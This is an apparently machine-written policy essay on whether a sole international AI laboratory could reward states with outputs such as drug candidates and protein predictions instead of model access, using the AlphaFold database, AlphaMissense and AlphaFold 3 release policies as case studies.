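# Sharing the results of advanced AI instead of the AI itself: what an international monopoly could give to states

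## What a sole international AI laboratory could share

Several proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) would allow only a single international laboratory to develop it. In 1946 the United States similarly proposed, first in the Acheson-Lilienthal report and then in the Baruch Plan, to put the dangerous parts of atomic energy under one international authority. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the two ideas and warns that an AI monopoly would face some of the same obstacles.

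A government that closes its own AI programme, or promises never to start one, will want something in return. The laboratory could share what its AI produces, such as drug candidates, materials, proofs, forecasts and scientific databases, without sharing the AI itself. This would be a good arrangement if the products gave governments what they wanted without also giving them the dangerous power that the ban is meant to contain.

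### Models, weights and access

An AI model is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from training rather than from rules a programmer wrote. During training, computers process enormous amounts of data and gradually adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program gives good answers. Finding the weights is expensive. Dennis, Manning and colleagues (2025), in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), put the computing cost for OpenAI's GPT-4 at about $78 million. Copying the weights costs almost nothing because they are just a file. Anyone with the file and enough chips can run the model, modify it and remove its safeguards, and once the file has been shared, nobody can take it back.

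Most people use AI through remote access. The model's weights stay on the developer's machines, and users send questions over the internet and get answers back. They can do this through an application such as ChatGPT or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's own software send questions, thousands an hour if needed. The developer can log the questions, refuse some and cut the customer off. An interviewee in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) says a cautious developer might first publish the research papers, then open an API, then release the weights.

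An output is a single finished result that someone has produced with a model, such as a molecule, a proof or a weather forecast. Capability is the power to produce new results at will. Anyone who holds the model's weights has that power outright, while anyone with unrestricted remote access has it for as long as the connection lasts.

### The MAGIC proposal

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), presents the plainest version of the one-laboratory idea. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work.) The consortium would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop AI above an agreed level. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else by limiting the computing power used for training. The paper suggests a ceiling of 10²⁴ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic),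 and governments would require companies that rent out cloud computing to refuse any larger job. To make the moratorium last, members would also track specialised chips and withhold them from states that stay outside the consortium or break its rules. The laboratory would have no internet connection, and its scientists would work in separate compartments under threat of prison for leaks.

The paper explicitly leaves political feasibility aside. That includes the question of what states would accept in exchange, which it discusses in about a paragraph.

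The authors expect the laboratory's first outputs to be scientific breakthroughs like AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. The laboratory would begin with narrow systems, each for one scientific task, and the authors give a cure for cancer and longer lives as examples of possible results. Someone would have to verify that each output poses no safety risk before it is released, but the authors do not specify who or by what standard. Because sharing information with one more recipient costs little or nothing, every member could have all of it, which would give states a further reason to join.

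MAGIC would share outputs at first. If its systems proved safe enough, the laboratory would move on to general-purpose AI, which member states might deploy, and the members would then divide the economic gains. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would have strong incentives to join even without access to the laboratory's internal research, a claim on which the whole idea of sharing results depends.

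AlphaFold is an awkward example because it is a narrow system for biology. Hausenloy and colleagues would leave narrow systems outside the laboratory alone, naming medical imaging and fraud detection, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would also permit narrow AI for biology and medicine during a long moratorium. A state might therefore be able to produce the first reward legally at home, without owing the laboratory anything. Unless the laboratory's results are clearly better than what permitted AI can deliver, they are a poor reason for a state to give anything up.

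Later proposals differ a good deal. *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, sets its ceiling at 10²⁷ operations, a thousand times MAGIC's, and gives the United States 52% of the votes. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would prohibit every party from building superintelligence, with no exception for a laboratory. Miotti's *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) also argues for prohibition. By contrast, *AI 2040*, by Larsen, Dean, Halstead and colleagues, calls for making AI research public and bringing dozens of companies up to the frontier. Even a ban does not remove the need for rewards. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, a group at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute that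 wants a worldwide halt, expects to have to attract reluctant states and proposes offering them supervised computing power and safe AI applications.

### Where outputs fit among the things to share

Claire Dennis, one of MAGIC's three authors, is also the first author of the GovAI report, which sorts what could pass from leading AI states to the rest into three kinds:

- development resources, meaning computing power, skilled people, data and knowledge of training methods;
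- access to advanced AI systems, through applications, APIs or published weights;
- financial proceeds, such as a share of AI companies' profits or of the tax on them.

A drug molecule is none of these, because nobody can build an AI from it or ask it questions, and it is not yet money. Dennis and colleagues come close to discussing the sharing of outputs in two places. They suggest that leading states might promise others "useful technologies" along with a share of the windfall, so that the others feel less need to race. They also favour AI applications for health, farming and public services in poorer countries, arguing that narrow applications raise fewer concerns about dual use (use for both peaceful and harmful purposes). *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025) proposes a newer scheme based on redistributing economic gains, transferring technology while building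 capacity, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. It also has no separate heading for results, but Forethought's proposal does include them. Countries outside Forethought's proposed project that agree not to train frontier models would get the right to trade in AI-generated products, along with restricted API access, some equity and a pledge that members will not use AI against their sovereignty.

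Under output-only sharing, states receive only that item, the outputs. They do not receive the model or the right to put their own questions to it freely.

Suppose a health ministry wants a drug against a parasite that is common in its country. With remote access, the ministry's chemists can ask the model for candidate molecules and ask again if they dislike the results. They can also ask it about unrelated subjects, such as crop yields or nerve agents. Under output-only sharing, the ministry sends its request to the laboratory, whose staff run the model, check the output and send back a molecule with supporting data. The ministry must make a new request if it wants a drug against another parasite.

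The laboratory could share commissioned results, which it produces at a state's request. It could also share stored predictions, which it computes in advance for every entry on a fixed list, such as the proteins in a catalogue, and then publishes. Nobody has to request a stored prediction, and the laboratory never learns who looked up which one.

The distinction between sharing outputs and giving access can blur. A laboratory that answered every request within a minute and refused none would in effect be running an API. Conversely, a developer can offer what Dennis and colleagues call structured access, in which an API limits what users may do with the model, and with enough limits this starts to resemble a laboratory that takes commissions. The remaining differences are who chooses the questions and whether a person with authority to refuse reviews the answer before it is released.

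### Benefit-sharing and power-sharing

*Sharing the AI Windfall* (Justen, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of offer the United States might make to other countries in exchange for cooperation on AI. Benefit-sharing leaves the balance of power between giver and receiver roughly as it was, while power-sharing changes it. Power-sharing includes giving another state the weights of a leading model, offensive military technology, or a veto over how the giver develops and deploys its AI. Benefit-sharing includes giving cash, new cures, diagnostic tools, and systems for predicting environmental disasters. Justen admits that the boundary is fuzzy, because enough money, given irrevocably, is also a form of power.

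Most of what a laboratory could send under output-only sharing would be benefits, and Justen doubts that these would be enough for the states that matter most. In Justen's example, China stops developing extremely advanced AI at the request of the United States, giving up its own means of keeping pace in exchange for a promise. The United States could later break that promise and keep the technology, leaving China with little for its sacrifice. A veto or a copy of the weights is much harder to take back than next year's medicines. Justen adds that a state in this position might even see an interest in attacking American data centres before the gap became too wide. The usual remedies, such as treaties, inspections and agreed penalties, may stop working if one side gains so large an advantage that it can break its word without consequences. Justen acknowledges having no solution to this problem.

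An international laboratory reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the building has to be in some country's territory and someone has to command the guards. Forethought proposes extensive power-sharing in response. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members, the leadership of any founding member could shut down the data centres, and each founding member would hold part of the encrypted weights. Countries that comply without being members would have none of these powers, but would get products, limited access and money.

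That division seems about right as a prediction of who would demand what, even for readers who dislike it as policy. A country with no advanced AI programme and no prospect of one gives up an option it could hardly have used. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) takes American models to be about seven months ahead of Chinese ones, so China would be giving up something very valuable. Justen notes that if the reward for stopping grows with how much a state has to stop, states may speed up AI development beforehand to get a larger reward.

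### The case for sharing outputs only

The argument for output-only sharing has three premises.

1. Outputs are cheap to copy, so the laboratory can give the same ones to every state.
2. Outputs do not carry capability. A state that has received a thousand of them still cannot make the next one for itself.
3. States value outputs enough to join, and to close or forgo their own programmes.

If all three hold, the laboratory can pay for the moratorium without undermining it.

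The laboratory's outputs would mostly be easy to copy, but this is less of an advantage than it seems. An article in Lawfare, an American publication on law and national security, points out that sharing a finished model between the United States and China would also be "effectively free". (The article proposes a joint laboratory because neither country could be sure that the other was sharing its best model.) Ease of copying is therefore no reason to share outputs rather than model weights. It also makes it hard to reserve outputs as a reward for the states that earned them. Once the laboratory has sent a database to a hundred governments, the others will soon have it too, and no government will need to sign a treaty to get it. This is less of a problem for commissioned results, because only members can request them, even if the results later leak.

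The argument therefore depends mostly on the premise about capability. That premise looks safe for a single molecule, since having the molecule doesn't give a state the ability to design others. But it fails for some other outputs, including one described in the MAGIC proposal itself. In its search for safer designs, the laboratory might find ways to get the same performance out of smaller opaque models. If it released those methods, Hausenloy and colleagues warn, others could apply them to the largest existing models and make them much more powerful. Such a method is a finished result, but a state could apply it to its own models the same week. They want such research vetted before the laboratory shares it, even with researchers from member countries.

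An output can also be dangerous without carrying any general capability. The recipe for a new toxin is dangerous even though it does not enable its holder to design a second one. The case for sharing only outputs therefore requires both that they carry no general capability and that they are safe to send.

There is little evidence on whether states would join in exchange for outputs. Hausenloy and colleagues expect them to join for the economic benefits and greater global safety. A state that fears uncontrolled AI might well join for the safety alone, in which case the outputs need not be worth very much. A state that does not share this fear would have to find the outputs worth everything it gave up. None of the AI proposals has been tried, so the record of other technologies is better evidence.

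### Four questions to put to an output

Outputs differ so much that it makes more sense to judge the argument separately for each type, and we can sort them into types by asking four questions.

The value of a result to a state depends partly on whether the state can use it without rare skill or equipment. People can act on a flood warning if they have a telephone and somewhere to go. To turn a drug candidate into a medicine, a state needs downstream capacity, which includes chemists, clinical trials, a regulator and a factory. Even the telephone can't be taken for granted. Dennis and colleagues cite figures that put only 37% of people in Sub-Saharan Africa online in 2023. When an output is harmful, a need for rare equipment is a protection because it limits who can use the output.

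A result can answer a single question, such as the shape of one protein, or a whole class of questions. A fast general procedure for factoring large numbers, for example, would let anyone who had it factor any such number from then on. Broad results are usually more valuable, but they also come closest to being capabilities themselves. Stored predictions fall in between because a list of them can be very long but is still finite.

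Research methods and data can both help a state build a substitute for the laboratory's model. Developers increasingly train models on text and examples that other models produced, so a large enough collection of the laboratory's answers could serve as training material for a state's own model. Dennis and colleagues count such synthetic data among the development resources, and say that making it in quantity and quality requires a powerful model. The risk grows with time if, as *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* expects, better algorithms eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware, because the ceiling on computing power would then become less effective.

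*Does the output help attack more than defence?* A vaccine design mostly protects people, unlike a design for a more contagious virus. Many outputs are harder to classify. Knowledge of a newly discovered flaw in common software helps its owners repair it but also helps attackers exploit it, and which happens first may depend on whom the laboratory tells first.

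## The AlphaFold protein structure database

The AlphaFold Protein Structure Database is a free online collection of more than 200 million predicted protein shapes. Google DeepMind, Google's AI research company, computed most of them with its AI system AlphaFold 2 and began publishing them in July 2021. An international laboratory might send its members stored predictions like these. Every country already has access to the database, so nobody could offer it as a reward for signing a treaty, but five years of use give a fair idea of how a country benefits from receiving such predictions.

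### Protein structures and AlphaFold 2

A protein is a chain of amino acids, small molecules that come in 20 standard kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional shape, called its structure, which largely determines what the protein does in the cell. Chemists also use the structure to see where a drug might attach. HIV, for example, needs an enzyme called protease to replicate. After biologists published the enzyme's structure in 1989, chemists designed molecules to fit into its binding site and block it, and regulators approved the first of the resulting drugs in 1995.

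Biologists can now cheaply read the order of a protein's amino acids from DNA, but finding the protein's shape is much harder. In X-ray crystallography, the most common method, researchers grow a crystal of the protein, fire X-rays at it, and work out the shape from how the rays scatter. The economists Hill and Stein (2026) estimate in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science* that one structure costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years. Since the 1970s, researchers have deposited about 130,000 distinct structures in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. Catalogues of amino-acid sequences list hundreds of millions of proteins, so fewer than one in a thousand has a structure found by experiment.

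Computing a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence would avoid the experiment, but even a small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10⁴⁷ possible shapes, far too many to try. Since 1994 a competition called CASP has tested prediction programs on structures that experimenters have solved but not yet released. Until 2016 the winners' average accuracy score rarely passed 40 out of 100. The first AlphaFold reached almost 60 in 2018 and AlphaFold 2 almost 90 in 2020, a level the assessors had long treated as equal to experimental accuracy. AlphaFold 2 compares related sequences from many organisms and finds statistical patterns that indicate which amino acids lie close together in the folded protein. It is nearly as accurate on proteins that resemble nothing in the archive, and a database of predictions for all proteins would be of little use otherwise.

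### What the database contains

Each of the original entries covers one protein and gives the predicted position of its parts in space, along with a confidence score from 0 to 100 for every amino acid. This score, called pLDDT, is the model's estimate of its own accuracy at that point. The website colours the structure by score. According to AIhub, a site that covers AI research, the colours are dark blue above 90, light blue from 70 to 90, yellow from 50 to 70, and red below 50. The protein displayed on the AlphaFold Database's front page, which may shield the malaria parasite from the immune system, has an average score of 85.57.

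The confidence score matters because a user who can't run an experiment has few other ways to judge a prediction. It is a good guide on average, but confident predictions can be wrong. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 predictions with experimental results, in which roughly 10% of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were in the wrong position. AlphaFold also usually predicts a protein's default shape, while a biologist may need the shape the protein takes when a drug or another protein is attached.

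The database's first release had 365,000 structures and covered almost all human proteins. Google DeepMind added 560,000 in December 2021 and took the total past 200 million in July 2022. The European Bioinformatics Institute (EMBL-EBI) hosts the database and is part of the European Molecular Biology Laboratory (EMBL), an intergovernmental research organisation. The CC BY 4.0 licence lets anyone, including companies, use the data as long as they give credit. EMBL and Google DeepMind renewed their partnership in October 2025 and updated the entries to match the latest catalogue of sequences.

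In March 2026 the partners added protein complexes, which are proteins joined together. Many proteins work only in this form. According to EMBL's *Millions of protein complexes added to AlphaFold database*, the first batch consists of pairs of identical proteins, mostly from 20 heavily studied species and from the pathogens that the World Health Organization considers most urgent. The team had computed about 30 million complexes. It put 1.7 million high-confidence pairs into the database, offered about 18 million lower-confidence ones for bulk download, and was still checking the rest, which are pairs of different proteins. EMBL estimates that recreating the hosted data would take around 17 million hours on graphics processors. At two dollars an hour, that would cost $34 million, which few university departments could pay.

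### Evidence of benefit to research

Hill and Stein's study, which the National Bureau of Economic Research summarised for general readers in *AI Tools and Scientific Innovation* (2026), has the most convincing design. It compares proteins whose structures had already been solved by experiment when the predictions came out with proteins whose structures had not. The solved proteins made up about 8% of a curated catalogue of 546,646, and the predictions added little to what biologists knew about them, but provided new information about the rest. If predictions help, research on the unsolved proteins should have grown faster after 2021 than research on the solved ones.

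After the AlphaFold database opened in 2021, the number of papers about previously unsolved proteins rose by 16 to 25% relative to papers about solved ones, or by 35 to 40% when counting only 2024 papers. These figures exclude papers that only report a structure. Solved proteins had started with 9 to 18 times as many papers each, so the comparison assumes that paper counts for both groups would otherwise have grown at the same rate, as they had before 2021. Papers on unsolved proteins were also about 50% more likely to cite AlphaFold, which makes it hard to attribute the increase to something else that happened that year.

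Hill and Stein then looked for the same effect in early drug research, using a public record of laboratory tests of whether molecules bind to proteins. They found no increase in tests on the newly predicted proteins in three years, though the estimate is noisy and drug companies keep many of their tests private. The likely reason is that companies want to know what a protein does in a disease before they test molecules against it, and they can't learn that from its structure alone. Hill and Stein also cite an estimate that drugs could act on up to 4,500 proteins, of which approved drugs target only about 15%. This is evidence against the alternative explanation that biologists had already solved the structures of all the promising drug targets.

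Sun, Choi and Yin (2026), in *AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers*, studied which proteins experimenters chose to work on. They sorted 245,396 Protein Data Bank entries into families of similar proteins and measured the share that came from families in which nobody had solved a structure before. That share had been falling by 1.2 percentage points a year. It stopped falling after AlphaFold 2 came out, and by late 2024 it was 4.4 points above the old trend. The change was concentrated in papers that cited AlphaFold and in proteins for which AlphaFold's confidence score was at least 70, as one would expect if the predictions caused it. Sun and colleagues don't claim to have isolated the cause, because laboratories were reopening after the pandemic and other protein models appeared around the same time.

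The third study has the broadest coverage but the weakest evidence of cause and effect. In *AI in Science*, Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025) analysed 5 million papers, clinical articles, patents and structures for the Innovation Growth Lab, an innovation policy research group. According to the lab's *Impacts of AI in Science*, Google DeepMind supported the work, but the lab kept full control of the methods and the report. Researchers who built on AlphaFold 2 submitted 45 to 49% more experimental structures than a baseline of other structural biologists, but published only 2.5% more papers. Patents were also 22.6 to 34.2% more likely to cite them or their papers. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson treat a citation of AlphaFold as a sign of use, which they admit overstates reliance on it, and they cannot rule out that better-funded laboratories adopted it first.

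The finding that AlphaFold's users became nearly half as productive again seems to conflict with Hill and Stein's finding that the total number of experimental structures deposited hardly changed. Part of the explanation is that these users account for a small share of deposits. Sun and colleagues link about a fifth of the structures deposited in 2024 to papers that cite AlphaFold. If the people behind that fifth had each raised their output by 45%, the world total would be only about 7% higher than otherwise, which is easy to miss in data that vary from quarter to quarter. The rest is probably that productive laboratories adopted AlphaFold sooner, which would make its effect on users look larger than it was. Both studies found that predictions did not replace experiments. Crystallographers use predictions as starting models, because X-ray data are much easier to interpret with a similar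 structure to start from. By early 2024, among teams that used this method on proteins with no close relative of known structure and named their starting model, more than half had taken it from AlphaFold.

The disagreement about medicine is harder to resolve. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson found that papers linked to AlphaFold 2 were about twice as likely as the baseline to be cited by a clinical article, but they found no such increase for researchers or laboratories. A clinical citation is also a much looser sign of progress than a molecule tested against a new target, which Hill and Stein failed to find. Google DeepMind is more optimistic than either. Hassabis, Jumper and colleagues (2025) write in *AlphaFold* that over 30% of AlphaFold-related research aims to understand disease better. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson put the share of disease-related papers at 9.4% among those that cite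 AlphaFold 2 directly and 14.8% among those further down the citation chain, compared with about 24% in structural biology in general. The definitions presumably differ, but the independent count gives no reason to think that AlphaFold has shifted research towards disease. A government that joined a treaty to get results like these would, after five years, have seen benefits for science but not yet new medicines.

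### Which countries gained

By March 2026 the database had over 3.4 million users in 190 countries. Hassabis and colleagues reported in November 2025 that more than 1 million users were in low- and middle-income countries. Use may be less equal than these figures suggest, because that category includes China, India and Brazil, and a user may be a student who looked at one protein once.

Publications are a better measure of results. Between 2019 and 2025, British researchers produced about 17 AlphaFold-related papers for every 1,000 of their other papers in the life sciences, and Americans about 14. The figure was 7 for China, 6 for India and for South Africa, 2 for Egypt and 1 for Nigeria. These counts divide each paper among its authors' countries and include work with any version of AlphaFold. Scientists in poor countries therefore used AlphaFold less even relative to how much they publish,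 although it was free.

High-income countries also took up AlphaFold earliest, and low-income countries typically lagged by around 21 months. Countries whose research systems were strong before AlphaFold existed take the first 16 places in a ranking of 77 countries by speed of adoption, output and standing in international collaborations. Armenia, the highest-ranked country with a weak research system, is 53rd. The ranking overstates how well the weak group did, since 30 of its 38 countries had too little data to be included.

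By contrast, *AI-qualizing Science* (Divakaruni, Bares and Phalippou, 2025) found that lower-ranked universities increased their share of protein research in top journals. This is still compatible with poor countries falling behind, because lower-ranked universities in rich countries already have laboratories, computers and students who know some biochemistry.

*Towards globally equitable bioinformatics adoption* distinguishes open access from "open utility", and attributes the gap between them to a lack of computers, training and institutional investment. African scientists describe a similar shortage. Emmanuel Nji co-founded BioStruct-Africa, a non-profit that trains structural biologists. In *AlphaFold can help African researchers to do cutting-edge structural biology*, Nji (2026) reports that the non-profit taught 20 researchers to use AlphaFold in 2024 and 100 in 2025, and hopes to train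 100 a year for a decade. A thousand specialists would be a large gain for the continent, but the last of them would not be trained until the mid-2030s, well over ten years after the data became available. *Leveraging AlphaFold for innovation and sustainable health research in Africa* warns that training will keep feeding a brain drain unless laboratories, funding and science policy also improve.

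This is the problem of downstream capacity. It arose here even though protein structures require less of that capacity than most outputs, since reading one takes only a computer and some training. A treaty that compensated poorer states with databases would therefore mostly benefit richer ones unless it also funded training and laboratories.

### The model was public too

AlphaFold is only partly a test of output-only sharing, because Google DeepMind also released the model. It published the code and trained weights in July 2021, the same month as the first structures, so a biologist whose protein was missing from the database could run AlphaFold 2 on it. None of the impact studies can cleanly separate the benefits of the stored predictions from those of the model, so the benefits above are an upper estimate of what the database would have achieved alone.

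Hill and Stein report that Google DeepMind left viral proteins out of the database for safety reasons. The omission did not last, because others had the model. Researchers at Lund University in Sweden built their own collection of nearly 27,000 viral structures, an idea the university's *AI powered viral protein models advance global health research* attributes to the gap in the official database. A laboratory at Seoul National University made over 350,000, and a group in Glasgow made over 85,000 from more than 4,400 viruses. In February 2026 the official database added the Korean and Scottish collections, according to EMBL-EBI's *AlphaFold Database welcomes community datasets*, which lists pandemic preparedness among the reasons.

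The hosts now distribute the viral protein structures that the developer had held back as too risky. That caution may have been excessive, since the structure of a known viral protein is useful for designing vaccines and falls far short of instructions for making a weapon. But this shows that a developer cannot hold back selected outputs once it has released the model that produces them. An international laboratory that kept the model to itself could have continued to withhold the structures, at least until somebody else trained a comparable model.

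The stored predictions remained valuable even to people who had the model. Running AlphaFold 2 on one protein is easy, but running it on 200 million is a large engineering project, and most users would rather look up the answer. This suggests that a database could meet much of the ordinary demand without giving users access to the model, especially when the questions are known in advance.

### Published structures as training data

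AlphaFold 2 shows how a large collection of published answers can become training data for a model. Its developers trained it on the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank, which biologists had published one at a time for half a century, and EMBL says open data played a pivotal role in its development. At $100,000 each, those 130,000 structures would have cost about $13 billion. The scientists who produced them wanted to share individual results, but they also supplied the data for a capability that none of them had.

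Predicted structures have since served the same purpose. In *Learning inverse folding from millions of predicted structures*, Hsu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to do the reverse of AlphaFold. It takes a shape and proposes a sequence of amino acids that would fold into it, which is a step in designing new proteins. There were too few experimental structures to train the model well, so they predicted 12 million more with AlphaFold 2, which enlarged the training set almost a thousandfold. The model recovered 51% of the amino acids in natural proteins it had not seen, almost 10 percentage points better than earlier methods. They ran AlphaFold 2 themselves, at a time when the database held only about a million entries, but the same predictions would be just as useful for training a new model if someone else had produced them.

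A Chinese group trained a protein language model directly on data from the database (Su and colleagues, 2023, *SaProt*). Such a model learns the regularities of proteins much as a chatbot learns those of text. The group used about 40 million sequences together with the matching AlphaFold structures, and the model beat established ones on a range of tasks, including predicting the effects of mutations.

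In both cases the new model could do things that AlphaFold 2 was not built to do. This counts against the premise that outputs carry no capability, since Google DeepMind could not have judged the database's risk only by considering what AlphaFold 2 could do. But the transfer was limited to knowledge about proteins, and nobody could train a general-purpose AI on forty million protein structures. A MAGIC-style treaty would permit narrow models like these anyway.

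Some features that make a database useful also make it better training material. Biologists use confidence scores to judge which predictions to trust, and someone training a model could use them to discard poor examples. Since October 2025, users have also been able to download the sets of related sequences from which AlphaFold made each prediction. Biologists want these to study evolution, but together with the structures they provide the pairs of inputs and answers needed to train an imitation of the original model. A laboratory worried about imitation could withhold the inputs, or let users look up entries one at a time instead of downloading millions. The second measure would slow imitators more, but it would also shut out researchers who search the whole collection for patterns.

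## Stored predictions and results on request: AlphaMissense, AlphaFold 3 and AlphaGenome Atlas

Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 both as a model and as a database of its predictions. Three later releases separated the model from its predictions more clearly. The company published a table of AlphaMissense's predictions but did not release the trained model. It also withheld the AlphaFold 3 model at first, and let people submit a few requests a day instead. When it published AlphaGenome Atlas, an enormous table of predictions about human DNA, academics already had the underlying model.

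| Release | What people got at first | What Google DeepMind held back | Other access |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaMissense, September 2023 | Scores for 71 million human protein variants, and the code | Weights; commercial use of the scores | Commercial use of the scores from March 2024 |
| AlphaFold 3, May 2024 | A website with ten predictions a day | Code, weights, predictions for new drug molecules, commercial use | Code from November 2024, with weights for academics on request |
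| AlphaGenome Atlas, September 2026 | Predictions for 9 billion DNA changes, free for non-commercial use | Commercial use, until companies can buy a licence | The model, already open to academics |

### AlphaMissense: the answers without the weights

A missense variant is a change to one letter of DNA that replaces one amino acid in a protein with another. Most do little or no harm, but some cause diseases such as sickle-cell anaemia. According to Google DeepMind's *A catalogue of genetic mutations to help pinpoint the cause of diseases* (2023), the average person carries more than 9,000 missense variants, and experts have classified only about 0.1% of the 71 million possible ones. A doctor who finds an unfamiliar variant in a sick child often can't tell whether it caused the illness.

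Google DeepMind made AlphaMissense by training AlphaFold further on records of which variants are common in humans and closely related primates. A variant that many individuals carry is probably harmless, while one that has never been observed is more likely to be harmful. The model gives each variant a score from 0 to 1. Google DeepMind chose cut-offs that gave 90% precision on a database of known disease variants. These classified 57% of the 71 million variants as likely harmless and 32% as likely harmful, and left the other 11% undecided.

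The company published all these scores, along with scores for 216 million possible replacements of one amino acid by another, many of which would take more than one change in the DNA. It also published the code but not the weights. Ecosyste.ms' *AlphaMissense*, an entry in an index of scientific software, reproduces the code page, including its warning that the code is not meant for new predictions. The company gave no reason for withholding the weights, either on that page or in its announcement. The motive may have been commercial, since at first companies were not allowed to use even the scores. It may also have been biosecurity, since anyone with the weights could have tried to score mutations in a virus, whereas the table covers only human proteins. Whatever the motive, a fixed list is easier to keep safe because the publisher decides once which questions to answer and doesn't have to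 screen the users afterwards.

Geneticists could easily use the table. EMBL-EBI's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the institute added the scores to reference databases that researchers already consult.

Outsiders could also check the scores, because they had all of them. *A comprehensive framework for the interpretation of TTN missense variants* (2026) relies on a recalibration by Bergquist and colleagues, who found that clinical laboratories can treat a high score as strong evidence that a variant is harmful, but only above a stricter cut-off than Google DeepMind had recommended. Others found that the scores are close to useless for IRF6, a gene linked to cleft lip and palate. *Genetic variant classification by predicted protein structure* compares AlphaMissense with experiments in zebrafish on variants of this gene. Of 18 variants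 that proved harmless in the fish, AlphaMissense had labelled 15 as harmful. People who have only the table can discover errors like this and warn each other, but they can't retrain the model to correct them.

By 2026 researchers had an alternative to AlphaMissense. *Compressing the collective knowledge of ESM into a single protein language model* (2026) introduces VESM, a family of academic models, and provides scores for the same 71 million variants and 216 million replacements. The VESM team also released the weights, so researchers can run the models on cases that neither table covers.

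### AlphaFold 3: a few answers a day

Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs, which uses AI to develop drugs, described AlphaFold 3 in *Nature* on 8 May 2024. AlphaFold 2 had mainly predicted the shapes of proteins. AlphaFold 3 could also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most drugs.

This time the companies released no code. They offered a free website, AlphaFold Server, where users could enter molecules and receive the predicted structure. The site allowed ten predictions a day and no commercial use. Users had to pick small molecules from a fixed list, so a chemist could not enter a new drug candidate. This was still a form of remote access, since users chose their own questions and no staff reviewed the answers. But the quota and the fixed list make it the closest of the three releases to a laboratory that produces results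 on request.

Many scientists were angry. In an open letter to the editors of *Nature*, *AlphaFold3 Transparency and Reproducibility*, Wankowicz, Beltrao and colleagues complained that researchers could neither verify the AlphaFold 3 paper's claims nor use the model on a large scale. More than 650 people had endorsed the letter by 16 May, and GEN, a biotechnology magazine, reported over 1,000 endorsements by the end of the month.

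The quota affected some users much more than others. Roland Dunbrack, a structural biologist who signed the letter, told GEN that a cell biologist interested in one interaction could enter a few jobs and get a result. People who develop methods need thousands of predictions. Google DeepMind soon raised the limit to 20 a day, but at that rate one user would need 137 years to test a million molecules against a single protein. The fixed list of molecules restricted drug research more than the quota did, because users could not predict how proteins bind to new drug candidates, the use that had made the paper exciting.

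Withholding the code and weights also made AlphaFold 3 harder to check and trust. Dunbrack, who reviewed the paper for *Nature*, repeatedly asked for the code and did not get it. The paper came with pseudocode, an outline of the program in near-ordinary language, which Wankowicz and colleagues expected would take months to turn into working software. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a systems biologist at Columbia University, told GEN that many people had learned where AlphaFold 2 succeeds and fails by studying the model itself, and that they could not do this for AlphaFold 3 without the weights. A large published table of predictions is easier to check. The researchers who tested AlphaMissense on IRF6 could look up the 37 scores they needed, and a recalibration can use far more. At ten AlphaFold 3 predictions a day, a test on several thousand structures would take a year.

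A laboratory that shares only outputs could fix some of this by raising the quota, accepting new molecules and letting independent examiners test the model on its premises. But the letter's signatories also wanted to modify the model and build new tools from it, as they had with AlphaFold 2. That is a demand for capability, which no quota of outputs would satisfy.

The protest is imperfect evidence of what governments would accept, partly because some of the anger was directed at the journal. Wankowicz and colleagues wrote that the same disclosure would have been appropriate for an announcement on a company's website, and they accused *Nature* of failing to enforce its own rules. A laboratory that announced its results without publishing them as a scientific paper would avoid that complaint. The signatories were also mostly scientists, who may care more about model weights than a health minister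 would, although the minister's scientific advisers would be similar to the signatories.

### The reversal and the rebuilt models

About a week after the paper appeared, when the letter had more than 500 signatures, Google DeepMind promised to release the model, including its weights, for academic use within six months. It published the code in November 2024 and let academics apply for the weights, but companies still could not use the model. According to a news report reposted by Human Progress, the release finally let scientists predict how proteins behave in the presence of potential drugs.

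By then others were building their own versions. AlQuraishi's group had started building one from the pseudocode within weeks. Chai Discovery, an American start-up, released a comparable model called Chai-1 in September 2024, and the Chinese companies Baidu and ByteDance produced others. In November a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1 and let anyone, including companies, use its code and weights. Boltz-2, released in June 2025, also predicts how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein, which matters to drug developers at least as much as the structure.

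So the commercial restriction on AlphaFold 3 became much less effective within about six months. Rebuilding the model was easier because the paper described the method and the experimental structures in the Protein Data Bank were public. An international laboratory could make rebuilding harder by keeping its methods secret, but it could not forbid the work under a treaty like MAGIC, which does not restrict narrow scientific models. Recipients dissatisfied with a quota may well build the capability themselves if they have the skill, as Baidu and MIT do and most health ministries do not.

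### The developers' reasons

Google DeepMind first defended the website as the right balance between giving researchers access and protecting commercial interests. That isn't unreasonable, since Isomorphic Labs was using AlphaFold 3 to look for drugs, and free weights would have given its competitors the same tool. A company that can't earn anything from its models may stop making them or keep them secret, and a limited website is more useful to science than a secret model. An international laboratory could avoid this problem if states funded it directly, although those states might still want to keep the best results for their own drug companies.

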